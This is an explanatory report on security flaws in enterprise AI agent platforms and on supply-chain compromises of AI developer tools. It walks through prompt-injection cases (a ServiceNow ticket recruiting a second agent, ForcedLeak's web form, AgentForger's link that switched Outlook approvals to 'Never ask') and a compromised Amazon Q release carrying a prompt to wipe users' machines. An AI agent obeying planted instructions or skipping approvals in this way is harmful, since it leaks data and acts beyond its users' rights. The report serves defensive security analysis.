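The hostile settings in the coding-agent cases came with a project. Companies that build their own agents usually start from a vendor's platform, which supplies many of the agents' settings. ServiceNow, whose software handles IT tickets and staff requests, and Salesforce, whose databases hold companies' customer records, both sell such platforms. Microsoft has Copilot Studio, Google has Dialogflow CX for customer service bots, and OpenAI has a builder for ChatGPT "workspace agents". An employee describes an agent, chooses the data and tools it can use, and publishes it, often without writing code.

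Vendors of enterprise agent platforms preselect some settings for every customer. They may also give every customer the same sample agents and list of trusted websites, so one poor choice can expose every company on the platform. A vendor can fix a coding error centrally, but if it considers a default correct, each customer has to find the setting and change it.

### ServiceNow agents that recruited one another

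Agents in Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product, can pass work to each other. When one cannot finish a task, a background component looks for another that can. According to AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for business software, this depends on three properties, all on by default. The language model must support the feature, and both models that customers could choose did. The agents must belong to the same team, and ServiceNow automatically puts agents that share a chat assistant on one team. Each agent must also be "discoverable", which ServiceNow sets when someone publishes it.

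Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, deployed two agents that ship with the product to a channel that only an administrator could use. One reads an incident ticket and categorises it, and the other reads, creates and changes records. Costello also created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's. That user filed a ticket telling any agent that read it to copy the text of a second, restricted ticket into the new one, and to find another agent if it couldn't.

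The administrator then ran the categorising agent on the ticket, and it recruited the record agent. Because the agents were running with the administrator's rights, the record agent could copy the restricted text into the ticket, where the user who had filed the ticket could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. With other prompts, Costello got an agent to make a user an administrator and, on a system that could send mail, to email records to an outside address.

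ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. Costello blamed the default settings, telling The Hacker News (2025) in November that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI". But the defaults may not be enough to allow the attack, which works only when the agents' tools act without asking for approval. A setting that forces tools to skip approval is off by default, and in Costello's next ServiceNow test the same record agent asked before creating a record. AppOmni does not estimate how many customers let such tools run unsupervised.

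### BodySnatcher and a secret that every customer shared

That next test led to BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420), which an attacker could exploit without a ServiceNow account. ServiceNow lets outside programs such as Slack send messages to its chatbot through a public address. For each program, ServiceNow stores a secret that the program must present and a rule for matching its users to ServiceNow accounts. With its AI agents application, ServiceNow shipped new connections that had the same secret on every customer's system. These connections matched users by email address alone, without the login and approval steps of OAuth account linking. Anyone with the secret and an administrator's email address could send messages as that administrator.

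This was not very useful by itself, because the chatbot's replies went to an address fixed in advance and the attacker couldn't read them. The worst outcome AppOmni describes at this stage is a convincing request to the IT help desk. Costello therefore looked for a route from the chatbot to the agents, and found an internal function that starts any active agent, even one that nobody has deployed to a chat channel. ServiceNow's interface hid the script containing the function's identifier and input names, but an administrator could print the script's roughly 1,000 values with one line of code.

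The record agent also had the same identifier everywhere, as did the administrator role. Without logging in, Costello impersonated an administrator and asked the agent to create a new user with that role. The agent asked for confirmation because its tool was in supervised mode. An attacker would never see the question, but could wait eight to ten seconds and send another message telling the agent to proceed. An ordinary password reset then gave access to the new account. In the ticket attack, an approval step would have put the question to the real administrator, but in BodySnatcher the attacker could approve the request while impersonating the administrator.

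ServiceNow supplied both the shared secret and the weak matching rule at fault here, and it treated the flaw as a vulnerability. AppOmni reported it on 23 October 2025, and within a week ServiceNow had replaced the secret and removed the record agent. Customers who run their own copies had to install an update. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) dates the public record to 12 January. AppOmni, which sells a product to guard against such attacks, calls the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability so far.

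An endpoint scan could have sent requests to the same public address, but it would have needed the secret, the hidden function and the agent's identifier. Costello used an administrator's account to work out how these fitted together. The scan would also have received no reply to grade, as the evidence was a new name in the list of administrators.

### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets companies put a form on their website where strangers, such as visitors to a conference stand, can leave their details. Each submission becomes a record in the company's customer database. In September 2025 the security company Noma published ForcedLeak, an attack that used the form to submit instructions for Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. The instructions took effect only when an employee asked the agent about the record. According to The Hacker News (2025),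 the agent answered the employee but also followed the instructions and put customer data into the address of an image.

Salesforce's content security policy still listed the expired domain my-salesforce-cms.com as trusted. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that anyone could buy the domain for $5. An attacker who bought it would not have needed the relay through a trusted service that EchoLeak required. Noma confirmed the attack when the stolen data reached its server.

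*ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the flaw had a CVSS score of 9.4 and affected only organisations that had switched on Web-to-Lead. The form was working as designed, and the outdated domain was on Salesforce's own list of trusted addresses, where customers had no reason to look. Salesforce took back the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. These changes block that route for leaking data but don't prevent an agent from following instructions submitted through a form. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, repeats Noma's advice to search existing records for suspicious submissions.

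A few weeks earlier Salesforce had changed a default for all its customers. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a summary of talks the security company Zenity gave in August 2025, describes a similar attack in which the attacker submitted text through a public form for support cases. When a sales representative asked Salesforce's Einstein assistant about open cases, the text made it change every contact's email address so that customers' mail would pass through the attacker's server. Affected users had enabled a ready-made action from Salesforce's library. Salesforce closed the report, saying its engineers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

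Salesforce's *Security Advisories* show that on 14 August the company began requiring human confirmation for two actions that update contacts. On 25 August it added the requirement to eight more actions, including password resets and order cancellations. The advisories don't mention Zenity. Confirmation would probably have interrupted the contact attack, but not ForcedLeak, which sent data out through an image and involved no such action to confirm.

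### Copilot Studio's connected agents

Zenity also attacked a copy of an agent that McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio and Microsoft had presented as an example. An email containing instructions made the agent reply to the attacker with customer data. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) called Zenity's report sobering, although its writer says they are instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports. Zenity found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the open internet. Microsoft paid an $8,000 bounty, and the text Zenity had used stopped working.

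A prompt scan could have come closer to finding this flaw than to finding the others in this group, because some of these agents answer anyone without requiring a login. The scanner could have asked such an agent what information and tools it had access to.

Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents* describes a 2025 Copilot Studio feature that lets agents use the tools and knowledge of other agents in the same environment (a company's container for agents and data). The feature was on by default for every new agent. The owner couldn't see which agents had connected, and the called agent's activity log stayed empty. In Zenity's demonstration, a support agent could send email from the company's support address, using its author's login. An insider connected another agent to it and sent email in the company's name.

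Zenity describes this access as working by design and reports no patch. It recommends switching the feature off before publishing an agent and preventing sensitive tools from running on the author's login. Either change would have blocked the demonstration.

### One edit permission in Google's Dialogflow CX

Developers can add short Python programs, called Code Blocks, to a Dialogflow CX agent, for example to check what a customer has typed. Google runs this code on its own servers. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (7 July 2026) reports that all agents with Code Blocks in the same Google Cloud project shared one runtime environment.

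Adding a Code Block takes a single permission, `dialogflow.playbooks.update`, which an administrator can limit to one agent. Testing in its own Google Cloud project, Varonis found that a Code Block on one agent could overwrite a file in the shared environment that runs Code Blocks for every agent in the project that uses them. The replacement file could read conversations, send them to an outside server, and make a bot ask its users to log in again. If the attacker restored the original Code Block, Google's console looked normal while the altered file kept running, and Google's logs did not record the change. The environment could also reach the internet even when the customer had set up Google's perimeter against data leaving the project.

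The attacker needed edit rights on at least one agent, so The Hacker News (2026) describes an insider or a stolen developer account as the realistic threat. Those rights also let the holder run programs alongside other teams' agents, because Google's code had not separated them. Varonis reported the problem in November 2025. Google accepted it as a flaw, issued an initial fix in April 2026 and completed it in June, without assigning a CVE number. Neither company knows of any attacks.

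Google's agent products have had related problems with permissions. Tenable found that someone who could edit a Dialogflow agent's tools could use them to call other Google Cloud services without permission for those services, because the tools ran under a more powerful identity belonging to Dialogflow. Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42 showed that agents on Vertex AI, another Google platform, had overly broad permissions by default. Google revised its Vertex AI documentation to explain how the platform uses accounts, much as ServiceNow had revised its own documentation.

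### A link that built its own ChatGPT agent

In ChatGPT's builder for workspace agents, a user describes an agent, connects services such as Outlook or Slack, decides which actions need approval, and publishes the result. Zenity Labs found that a link to the builder could contain a prompt that ran as soon as the page loaded. The Copilot link attacks used the same weakness, but here the effects lasted longer than one conversation.

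Zenity called the attack AgentForger. The victim had to be logged in, have access to workspace agents, and have previously connected at least one service. One click on the link made the builder create an agent, attach the connected services, publish the agent, and schedule it to run every five minutes. On each run, the agent searched the victim's mailbox for messages from the attacker, followed the instructions in them, and emailed back the results. In Zenity's follow-up tests, the agent mapped the company's staff and projects and found passwords in Slack messages.

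Actions such as sending mail were set to "Always ask" by default, but the prompt in the attacker's link told the builder to change Outlook to "Never ask". Zenity blames both the code that ran a stranger's text without confirmation and the decision to let plain-language instructions change approval settings. OpenAI accepted the report on 5 June 2026, a day after receiving it, and fixed the flaw on 8 June. According to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), the fix removed the part of the link that carried the prompt. Zenity reports no change to the builder's ability to change approval settings, which OpenAI may well regard as a convenience.

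### What a prompt test of one agent leaves out

If a company had scanned ServiceNow's categorising agent alone, a prompt asking it to copy another ticket would probably have failed, because it relied on another agent to do the copying. Adding the record agent to its team would not have been enough either. Scanners usually get a test account with few rights, which is sensible, but agents running with those rights couldn't have opened the restricted ticket. Costello needed an account with few rights to write the ticket and an administrator's account to ask about it.

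BodySnatcher used an agent that did not need to be in any chat channel, so a company that scanned every chatbot it had deployed would have missed it. The AgentForger agent did not exist until the victim clicked. With Dialogflow, a team could have scanned its own bot and reviewed its own Code Blocks without finding anything, because the hostile code entered through another team's bot. A scan might have caught a request for a password, but only if the scan ran during an attack.

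The people who found these vulnerabilities worked in systems they controlled, where they had the administrator's view as well as the chat. They could see which agents shared a team or an environment, whose permissions each agent used, and what the vendor had switched on at installation. A company's own security staff can see all this too, but outsiders often can't. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, found no third-party testing of ServiceNow's agents. Testing a fresh trial system shows the vendor's defaults but not what the company's employees have changed since.

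### Checking settings without sending a prompt

A configuration checker reads a platform's settings through an administrator's access and compares them with a list of rules. The necessary information is often easy to read. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* describes separate switches for whether an agent is active and whether it is discoverable, and ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* lists system properties with their default values. For the flaws above, a checker could have gone this far:

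| Flaw | What a checker could flag | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow agent discovery | Discoverable agents in one team, tools that act without approval | Whether the agents obey a planted ticket |
| BodySnatcher | Account matching without a second factor, unused active agents | The hidden function that starts any agent |
| ForcedLeak | A public form that feeds an agent, an expired domain on the allowed list | Whether the agent obeys text in the form |
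| Connected Agents | The switch itself, tools that use the author's login | Use of the feature, which the called agent's log omits |
| Rogue Agent | Accounts that can edit agents, unapproved Code Blocks | The writable shared file |
| AgentForger | A live agent with approvals off and a frequent schedule | The flaw in the link |

Checking settings works best for ServiceNow's agent discovery and for Connected Agents, because the risky setting is most of the problem. In BodySnatcher, someone with access to two customers' systems could also have found that their secrets matched, but a checker inside one company had no second secret to compare. For Rogue Agent and AgentForger, checking settings could at best have limited the damage or revealed it afterward.

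Microsoft (2026) published queries for ten common mistakes in Copilot Studio. They find agents that anyone can use without logging in, agents that send email to an address the model chooses, tools that run on the author's login, and passwords written into an agent's instructions or actions. Copilot Studio also runs what Microsoft calls an "automatic security scan" when someone builds or publishes an agent. This scan warns about settings such as missing authentication, so it is a different test from an endpoint scan. Microsoft gives the example of a help desk agent with more than half of the ten mistakes. An employee connects it to a customer database and turns off its login requirement because only colleagues will use it.

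A query of agent settings doesn't reveal whether a setting is a mistake. A public support bot is supposed to work without a login, so Microsoft advises asking the agent's owner before changing anything. A checker also finds only the problems that someone has written a rule for, and Microsoft's ten rules don't include one for Connected Agents.

The defaults can be hard to establish from public sources. Microsoft's post states that Copilot Studio tools use the end user's login by default, but also that agent creators leave their own login in place partly because it is the default for certain tools. In TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust says the platform defaults to the creator's credentials. Administrators who need to know have to check the tools in their own agents.

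## Compromised releases of AI developer tools

The flaws described so far were in products as their makers released them. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker changes the release, and users install the altered program as an ordinary update. Between July 2025 and October 2026, attackers did this to several tools that AI developers use, and in some cases stole real data.

### From source code to a developer's machine

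Developers usually keep a program's source code in a repository, often on GitHub. When a new version is ready, a build system (automated jobs on servers) tests the code, packages it and uploads it to a registry. The main registries are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and code editors have marketplaces for extensions. Traditionally, a registry accepts an upload from anyone who has the project's publishing token, a secret that may stay valid for months.

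The package then reaches the developer's machine, often without the developer choosing a version. Installers fetch the newest release unless told otherwise, and some editors update extensions automatically. A package can also pull in other packages it depends on, and it can run a script during installation. An attacker can enter at any of these stages:

| Altered tool | Where the attacker got in | Altered versions | Time available | Reach |
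|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant (VS Code extension) | Source code, with an overly powerful GitHub token | 1.84.0 | About six days from 17 July 2025 | Code shipped but failed to run |
| Nx, a build tool (npm) | Build system, then a stolen npm token | 19 versions of nx and related packages | Four to five hours from 26 August 2025 | Over 1,000 valid GitHub tokens leaked |
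| Cline, a coding agent (npm) | Stolen npm token | 2.3.0 | Eight hours on 17 February 2026 | About 4,000 downloads |
| LiteLLM, a library for calling AI models (PyPI) | Build system, then stolen PyPI credentials | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 40 minutes to two and a half hours on 24 March 2026 | 47,000 to 119,000 downloads |
| Claude Code extension (Cursor's marketplace) | Cache that serves the marketplace | 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 | 11 hours on 29 October 2026 | At most 5,000 users |

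### Amazon Q and a prompt to wipe the machine

According to Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands*, the attacker's change entered the extension's public source code on 13 July 2025, and Amazon released the altered version four days later. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the compromise to a GitHub token with excessive permissions in the build configuration. The attacker used the token to add code to the repository, and the build system automatically included that code in the next release.

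JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) describes code meant to start Amazon's command-line agent with a prompt to delete the contents of the user's machine and cloud account. A syntax error stopped the code from running, and AWS reports no changes to customer environments.

The compromise became widely known after the attacker contacted the news site 404 Media to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater", BeyondMachines reports. AWS first wrote that someone had attempted an unapproved change and that end users were unaffected. Two days later, AWS acknowledged in a revised bulletin that the malicious code had shipped with the extension. The attacker claimed to have gained administrator rights through a pull request, a proposed change that the project's owners can accept. Security researcher Michael Bargury searched GitHub's event logs and found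 no trace of one, according to CyberInsider. AWS's first bulletin credits unnamed security researchers with reporting the change, while GCVE's public record, *CVE-2025-8217*, lists the means of discovery as unknown.

### Nx and the AI agents already on the machine

The Nx malware used AI tools that developers had installed, although Nx itself is not an AI tool. The attacker got in through a GitHub job that Nx's maintainers had added on 21 August 2025. The job treated part of a pull request's title as a command, and anyone can open a pull request on a public project, so an outsider could write the command. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) traces the theft of the npm token to the setting that triggered the job.

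The attacker used the token to begin publishing altered packages at about 22:32 UTC on 26 August. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account, puts the exposure at four hours, while Kurmi's *s1ngularity* (2025), written for the security company StepSecurity, puts it at just over five.

An install script searched the machine for login keys, passwords, access tokens and cryptocurrency wallets. According to Okta's *The s1ngularity attack*, it also looked for the command-line agents for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q and used them to help find sensitive files. Kurmi calls this the first documented malware to use AI command-line tools in this way. The Amazon Q code would have done something similar a month earlier if it had worked.

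The malware uploaded the files to a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account. It also added a shutdown command to the files that run when a terminal opens. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* reports that several victims noticed these changes. isotope13 lists versions of an Nx editor extension that ran the newest Nx package automatically, so developers could be exposed without updating Nx themselves.

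Wiz counted more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens, dozens of working cloud and npm credentials, and about 20,000 leaked files, according to BeyondMachines. On 28 August, attackers used the leaked GitHub tokens to begin a second wave.

### Cline and the assistant that sorted bug reports

Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) reports that someone used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of its command-line agent at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. The only change from the previous release was an install script that also installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated the altered one seven minutes later. The Hacker News (2026) notes that Cline's editor extensions were unaffected.

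StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, and Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. As Cline points out, OpenClaw is legitimate software and the release delivered no malicious code, but thousands of people received an agent they had not asked for, and whoever held the token could have added something worse.

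SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* links the release to a prompt injection flaw that researcher Adnan Khan found in Cline's automated issue sorting. Many projects have an AI assistant read and label new bug reports, which anyone can file. If the assistant can also run commands in the build system, instructions in a report may lead it to run commands on a server that holds the project's secrets. This is called indirect prompt injection. In Nx's case, ordinary software ran a stranger's text as a command, whereas here the text could cause a model to run commands.

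To find such a route to a release, a tester has to file a report in a copy of the project, see which commands the assistant runs, and check which secrets those commands can read.

### LiteLLM and the crashed computer

LiteLLM lets a program call models from many suppliers through one interface, either as a library or through a gateway server that forwards requests. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, identifies the likely entry point as Trivy, a security scanner in the company's build system. The system fetched Trivy without specifying a version, so it ran a compromised copy. All the build jobs shared one environment, where the publishing credentials were stored as variables, so the compromised scanner could read them.

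The attacker uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026 and version 1.82.8 at 10:52, without changing the public source code. In 1.82.7, the malicious code ran only when a program loaded the gateway. In 1.82.8, it ran every time Python started, including during installation. Both collected login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) gives the clearest account of discovery of the five. A plugin running in Cursor had pulled in LiteLLM on a FutureSearch machine. Because of a bug, the malware started a new Python process that triggered it again, and the growing number of processes crashed the computer. A FutureSearch engineer investigated with Claude Code, and the company found that the version had no matching release on GitHub. Without the bug, the attack would probably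 have lasted longer.

Accounts differ on how long the compromised LiteLLM packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. Most of the gap in downloads comes from the longer window, since the rates are similar, at roughly 1,000 a minute in FutureSearch's count and 800 in PyPI's. PyPI's figures seem more reliable because PyPI runs the registry and its timeline puts the first user report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, by which time the packages had already been quarantined according to the shorter accounts. The number of downloads is not the number of victims, because one build system can download a package many times.

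According to FutureSearch, 2,054 (88%) of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depended directly on LiteLLM would have accepted an altered version. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway, pinned its dependencies to specific versions and was safe.

Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to AI companies, had confirmed a breach linked to the attack. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) describes Mercor as the first organisation to publicly acknowledge harm from the campaign. The extortion group LAPSUS$ claims to have taken about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) puts the number of exposed organisations at more than 2,500, but the figure comes from an AI-written summary.

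### An altered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

The October 2026 case has the most complete published account of how the attacker got in. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, it began when Fireworks AI, a company Cursor used for training and running models, exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it. Foma (2026) summarises the rest. The key opened a store of coding-agent traces, records of what agents had read and done, mostly from 2025. A few traces still contained customers' credentials. The attacker used these to reach Cursor's business software, then its internal systems, and finally the cache that serves its extension marketplace, and placed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension there.

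OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found that the altered extension differed from the normal one in only one file, which had 66 lines of malicious code ahead of the genuine program. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the code sent the attacker details such as the computer's name, its public internet address and the user's Git email. It also tried to let the attacker log in remotely, which failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights, but the attacker's key remained on the disk. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) reports that the earlier theft exposed the traces of fewer than 0.05% of Cursor's users.

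The altered copy appeared under Anthropic's name, so early reports misidentified its source. OpenSourceMalware named Open VSX, the public registry behind Cursor's cache, but Open VSX never held the malware. One researcher titled a post "Anthropic hacked", according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). An Anthropic employee replied that the company had neither built nor published the copy.

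### Why an endpoint scan is furthest from these cases

In all five cases, the attacker altered software before it reached developers, and nothing in the published accounts suggests a change to a model that a vendor served. A scan of Claude's API on 29 October would have received Claude's usual replies while the altered extension was contacting the attacker's server from developers' computers. Scanning through an altered program would hardly have helped, because a LiteLLM gateway could forward every prompt and return every answer correctly while the malware copied the gateway owner's keys.

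Endpoint scanning cannot detect these compromises because an installation triggers them, and the evidence is in the package's files, the machine's processes and its network traffic. Scanning is most relevant to the prompts that the Amazon Q and Nx code sent to command-line agents. A tester could have asked the same models to wipe a disk or hunt for passwords and recorded whether they refused. The results would have been useful, but they would not have revealed that a release contained the prompt.

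Even a test that examines the right thing can miss a short window. A perfect test of the newest release, run at one random moment each week, would have had about a 1.5% chance of running during LiteLLM's window, by PyPI's figures, and under a 7% chance for the Cursor marketplace. Only Amazon Q's window, at six days, was long enough to give the test a good chance.

### Comparing packages, signing builds and watching registries

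Package comparison checks a published package against its source code or previous release. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, presents LiteLLM as a case where the package did not match the source. LiteLLM later compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with their source code and found them clean. Comparison with the previous release would have shown the install script added to Cline. Comparing Amazon Q with its source would have found no mismatch because the attacker had changed the source first, so someone had to read the new code to detect the change.

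A signed build carries a cryptographic record of who built it or which build job produced it. Trusted publishing, a related method, replaces the permanent token with a short-lived credential that the registry issues only to a named build job. Nx, Cline and LiteLLM all switched to publishing with credentials tied to a build job after their incidents. FutureSearch argues that trusted publishing would have prevented the LiteLLM attack, since a stolen PyPI token would not have been enough to publish a release.

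An attacker who controls the approved build job can still produce a properly signed malicious package. *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Socket, 2026) reports ten such versions in August, all with valid provenance records, which show where a package came from. In October, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) described a flaw in the trusted publishing system itself. A signature would not have stopped the Amazon Q release either, because Amazon's own build system made it.

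Registry monitors check new uploads for signs of malware, such as a new install script or an unfamiliar server address. PyPI gives selected outside researchers a faster way to report malware and automatically quarantines a package after enough of their reports. This worked for telnyx, a package hit in the same campaign as LiteLLM, but the quarantine still came 3 hours 42 minutes after upload.

PyPI therefore also recommends that developers wait before installing new releases, and gives three days as an example. A three-day delay would have protected users from every altered release here except Amazon Q's, which was available for longer. The delay also holds back urgent security fixes unless the developer makes an exception for them.

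## Flaws that automated probing found or could have found

Outside testing was unlikely to catch the altered releases, but other serious flaws in AI products were exposed to anyone who probed the right public address. Automated tools found some of these flaws, and fairly simple tools could have found others.

What a tool can find depends largely on how it chooses its next test. Most of garak's probes are prompts written in advance. Web scanners such as ZAP follow fixed rules, as does COVScan, which tests account linking. An AI agent built for security testing is a language model with a command line and other tools. It chooses each next test based on the responses it gets, so nobody has to write the test beforehand.

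### How an AI agent got into McKinsey's Lilli

McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023 for its more than 43,000 employees, who use it to chat, analyse documents and search the firm's research. In February 2026 CodeWall, a startup that sells automated attack testing, used an AI agent to attack it. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent started with a domain name and no login, and found public documentation for more than 200 of Lilli's endpoints, 22 of which did not require a login.

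One of the 22 wrote users' search queries to a database. Each request to it contained field names and values in JSON, a common data format. Lilli's software handled the values safely, but it copied the field names straight into the database command. Anyone could change what the database did by putting part of a command where a field name belonged. This is SQL injection, one of the oldest types of web flaw.

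The agent's clue was that Lilli's error messages repeated the field names word for word. It made 15 further attempts, learning a little more about the command from each error, until the database returned live records. It then combined the injection with an insecure direct object reference, the type of flaw PluginLab had, to read individual employees' search histories. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the break-in took two hours and $20 of model usage.

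CodeWall reported the flaw on 1 March. McKinsey secured the open endpoints and blocked access to the documentation the next day, and CodeWall published its account on 9 March.

CodeWall writes that ZAP missed the injection when run against Lilli, and that McKinsey's own scanners had found no issues in over two years. Price told The Stack that outside penetration testers had missed the injection too. CodeWall sells an alternative to these methods, and McKinsey did not address the claims in its statement. CodeWall also doesn't describe how it configured ZAP, and a scanner that only follows links may never reach an endpoint listed in separate documentation.

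Still, the explanation is plausible, because scanners usually alter the values in a request but not the field names, where the flaw was. A scanner with a rule for altering field names could have found it. A much simpler script could have found the open endpoints by requesting every documented address without logging in and listing those that responded.

An endpoint scan of Lilli's chat would have required an employee's login and would have evaluated the answers of a model that was not involved in the break-in.

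### How much CodeWall reached

CodeWall says the accessible data included 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and 95 configurations containing system prompts, the operator's standing instructions to the model. McKinsey told The Stack that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

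In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up*, Kiledjian (2026) considers the flaw credible but the claimed scope unproven. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and did not distinguish data it could have reached from data it read or copied. Kiledjian also doubts that 15 attempts in two hours could establish full read and write access to a production database.

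CodeWall's and McKinsey's accounts can both be true. CodeWall mentions seeing an employee identifier, which isn't client data, and the 46.5 million may be a count of database rows rather than of messages anyone read. Price says McKinsey's team read and amended the post before publication. If so, there is little doubt that the flaw existed, though the figures could still be wrong.

Lilli's system prompts were in the same database. CodeWall argues that an attacker could have rewritten them and so changed the advice Lilli gave every consultant, but it does not report trying this. A clean endpoint scan run before such a change would not have shown how the chatbot behaved afterward. CodeWall also says that changing a prompt leaves no log trail, but Kiledjian calls this too absolute because some companies log changes to their databases.

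CodeWall's *Research & News* (2026) announces three more break-ins over the following weeks. At Boston Consulting Group, the agent found an address that let anyone run commands on a database with 3.17 trillion rows. At Bain, it found a login in a public JavaScript file. CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* reports that gaining a first foothold took 18 minutes. OODA Loop's *Bain Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey* reports that CodeWall could view nearly 10,000 conversations with the platform's chatbot.

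The remaining target was Jack & Jill, a London recruiting company whose AI agents talk to job seekers. According to The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter, then impersonated Trump*, Codewall's agent combined four flaws to gain full administrator access to company accounts within an hour. It then spoke to the recruiter's voice assistant for 28 rounds of conversation. The assistant's guardrails held, although it addressed the agent as "Mr. President" when the agent claimed to be Donald Trump. A test of the conversation alone would have missed the four flaws.

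### What simpler tools could have flagged

In January 2025, just after the Chinese AI company DeepSeek became famous for its R1 model, Wiz checked which of the company's servers were reachable from the internet. It found about 30 subdomains, most of them harmless, and then checked for open ports other than the two that websites normally use. Two unusual ports led to a database that required no password. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys.

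Wiz found the database "within minutes", and The Stack's *DeepSeek left API keys plaintext logs exposed in easily found database* also stresses how basic the search was. A network scanner such as Nmap can find open ports like these. garak would have sent prompts to DeepSeek's model and would not have found the database. Because the log included chat history, a scan of the chatbot that month might have added its own prompts to the exposed data.

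Lenovo's customer service chatbot, Lena, had a flaw much closer to what an endpoint scan tests. Cybernews' *Lenovo "Lena" AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a single 400-character prompt that began with an ordinary question about a laptop, then told Lena to answer in HTML and include an image that did not exist. When the image failed to load, code in the answer sent the browser's session cookies to the researchers' server. Lenovo's system also saved the answer in the chat history, so a customer who asked for a human could make a support agent's browser run the same code and expose the agent's login. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025) covered the report that August, by which time Lenovo had acted on it.

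Any visitor could type that prompt, so a scanner could have sent it too, but its detector would have had to treat HTML in a reply as a failure. Even then, the scan could show only that Lena produced the code. A tester had to open the conversation in a browser to find out whether the code ran, and someone had to open it on the support side to show the risk to Lenovo's staff. The prompt also requested its output formats in the order that Lenovo's server expected, which a stock prompt probably would not have done. Cybernews doesn't mention using a scanner.

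Fixed probes work best for finding system prompts that a chatbot reveals when asked, because the scanner sends the request through the chat and the leak appears in the reply. A model may invent convincing instructions, so a detector needs the real ones for comparison, which the operator has but an outsider usually doesn't. A leak matters more if the operator put secrets or access rules in the prompt.

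LiteLLM's gateway also had a database injection flaw, separate from the altered releases of March 2026. Attackers exploited it within 36 hours of its disclosure that April. Here too, a scan through the gateway would have tested only the model behind it. A tool that compares installed versions with a list of known flaws can easily find a flaw like this once it is public, but a weekly check has only a 21% chance of running in the first 36 hours after disclosure.

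This table compares what could have found the other flaws with what did:

| Flaw | Simple tool that could have flagged it | What found it |
|---|---|---|
| Lilli's open endpoints | Script that requests each documented address without a login | CodeWall's AI agent |
| Lilli's database injection | Web scanner with a rule for altering field names | CodeWall's AI agent, after ZAP missed it, according to CodeWall |
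| Bain's exposed login | Search of public scripts for passwords | CodeWall's AI agent |
| DeepSeek's open database | Network scanner | Wiz's researchers |
| Lena's HTML answers | Chat probe with an HTML detector, for the first step only | Cybernews' researchers |

### AI agents as security testers

CodeWall chose which break-ins to publish, so the published ones don't show how often its agent fails. Researchers have measured failures as well as successes, mostly on targets whose flaws they already knew.

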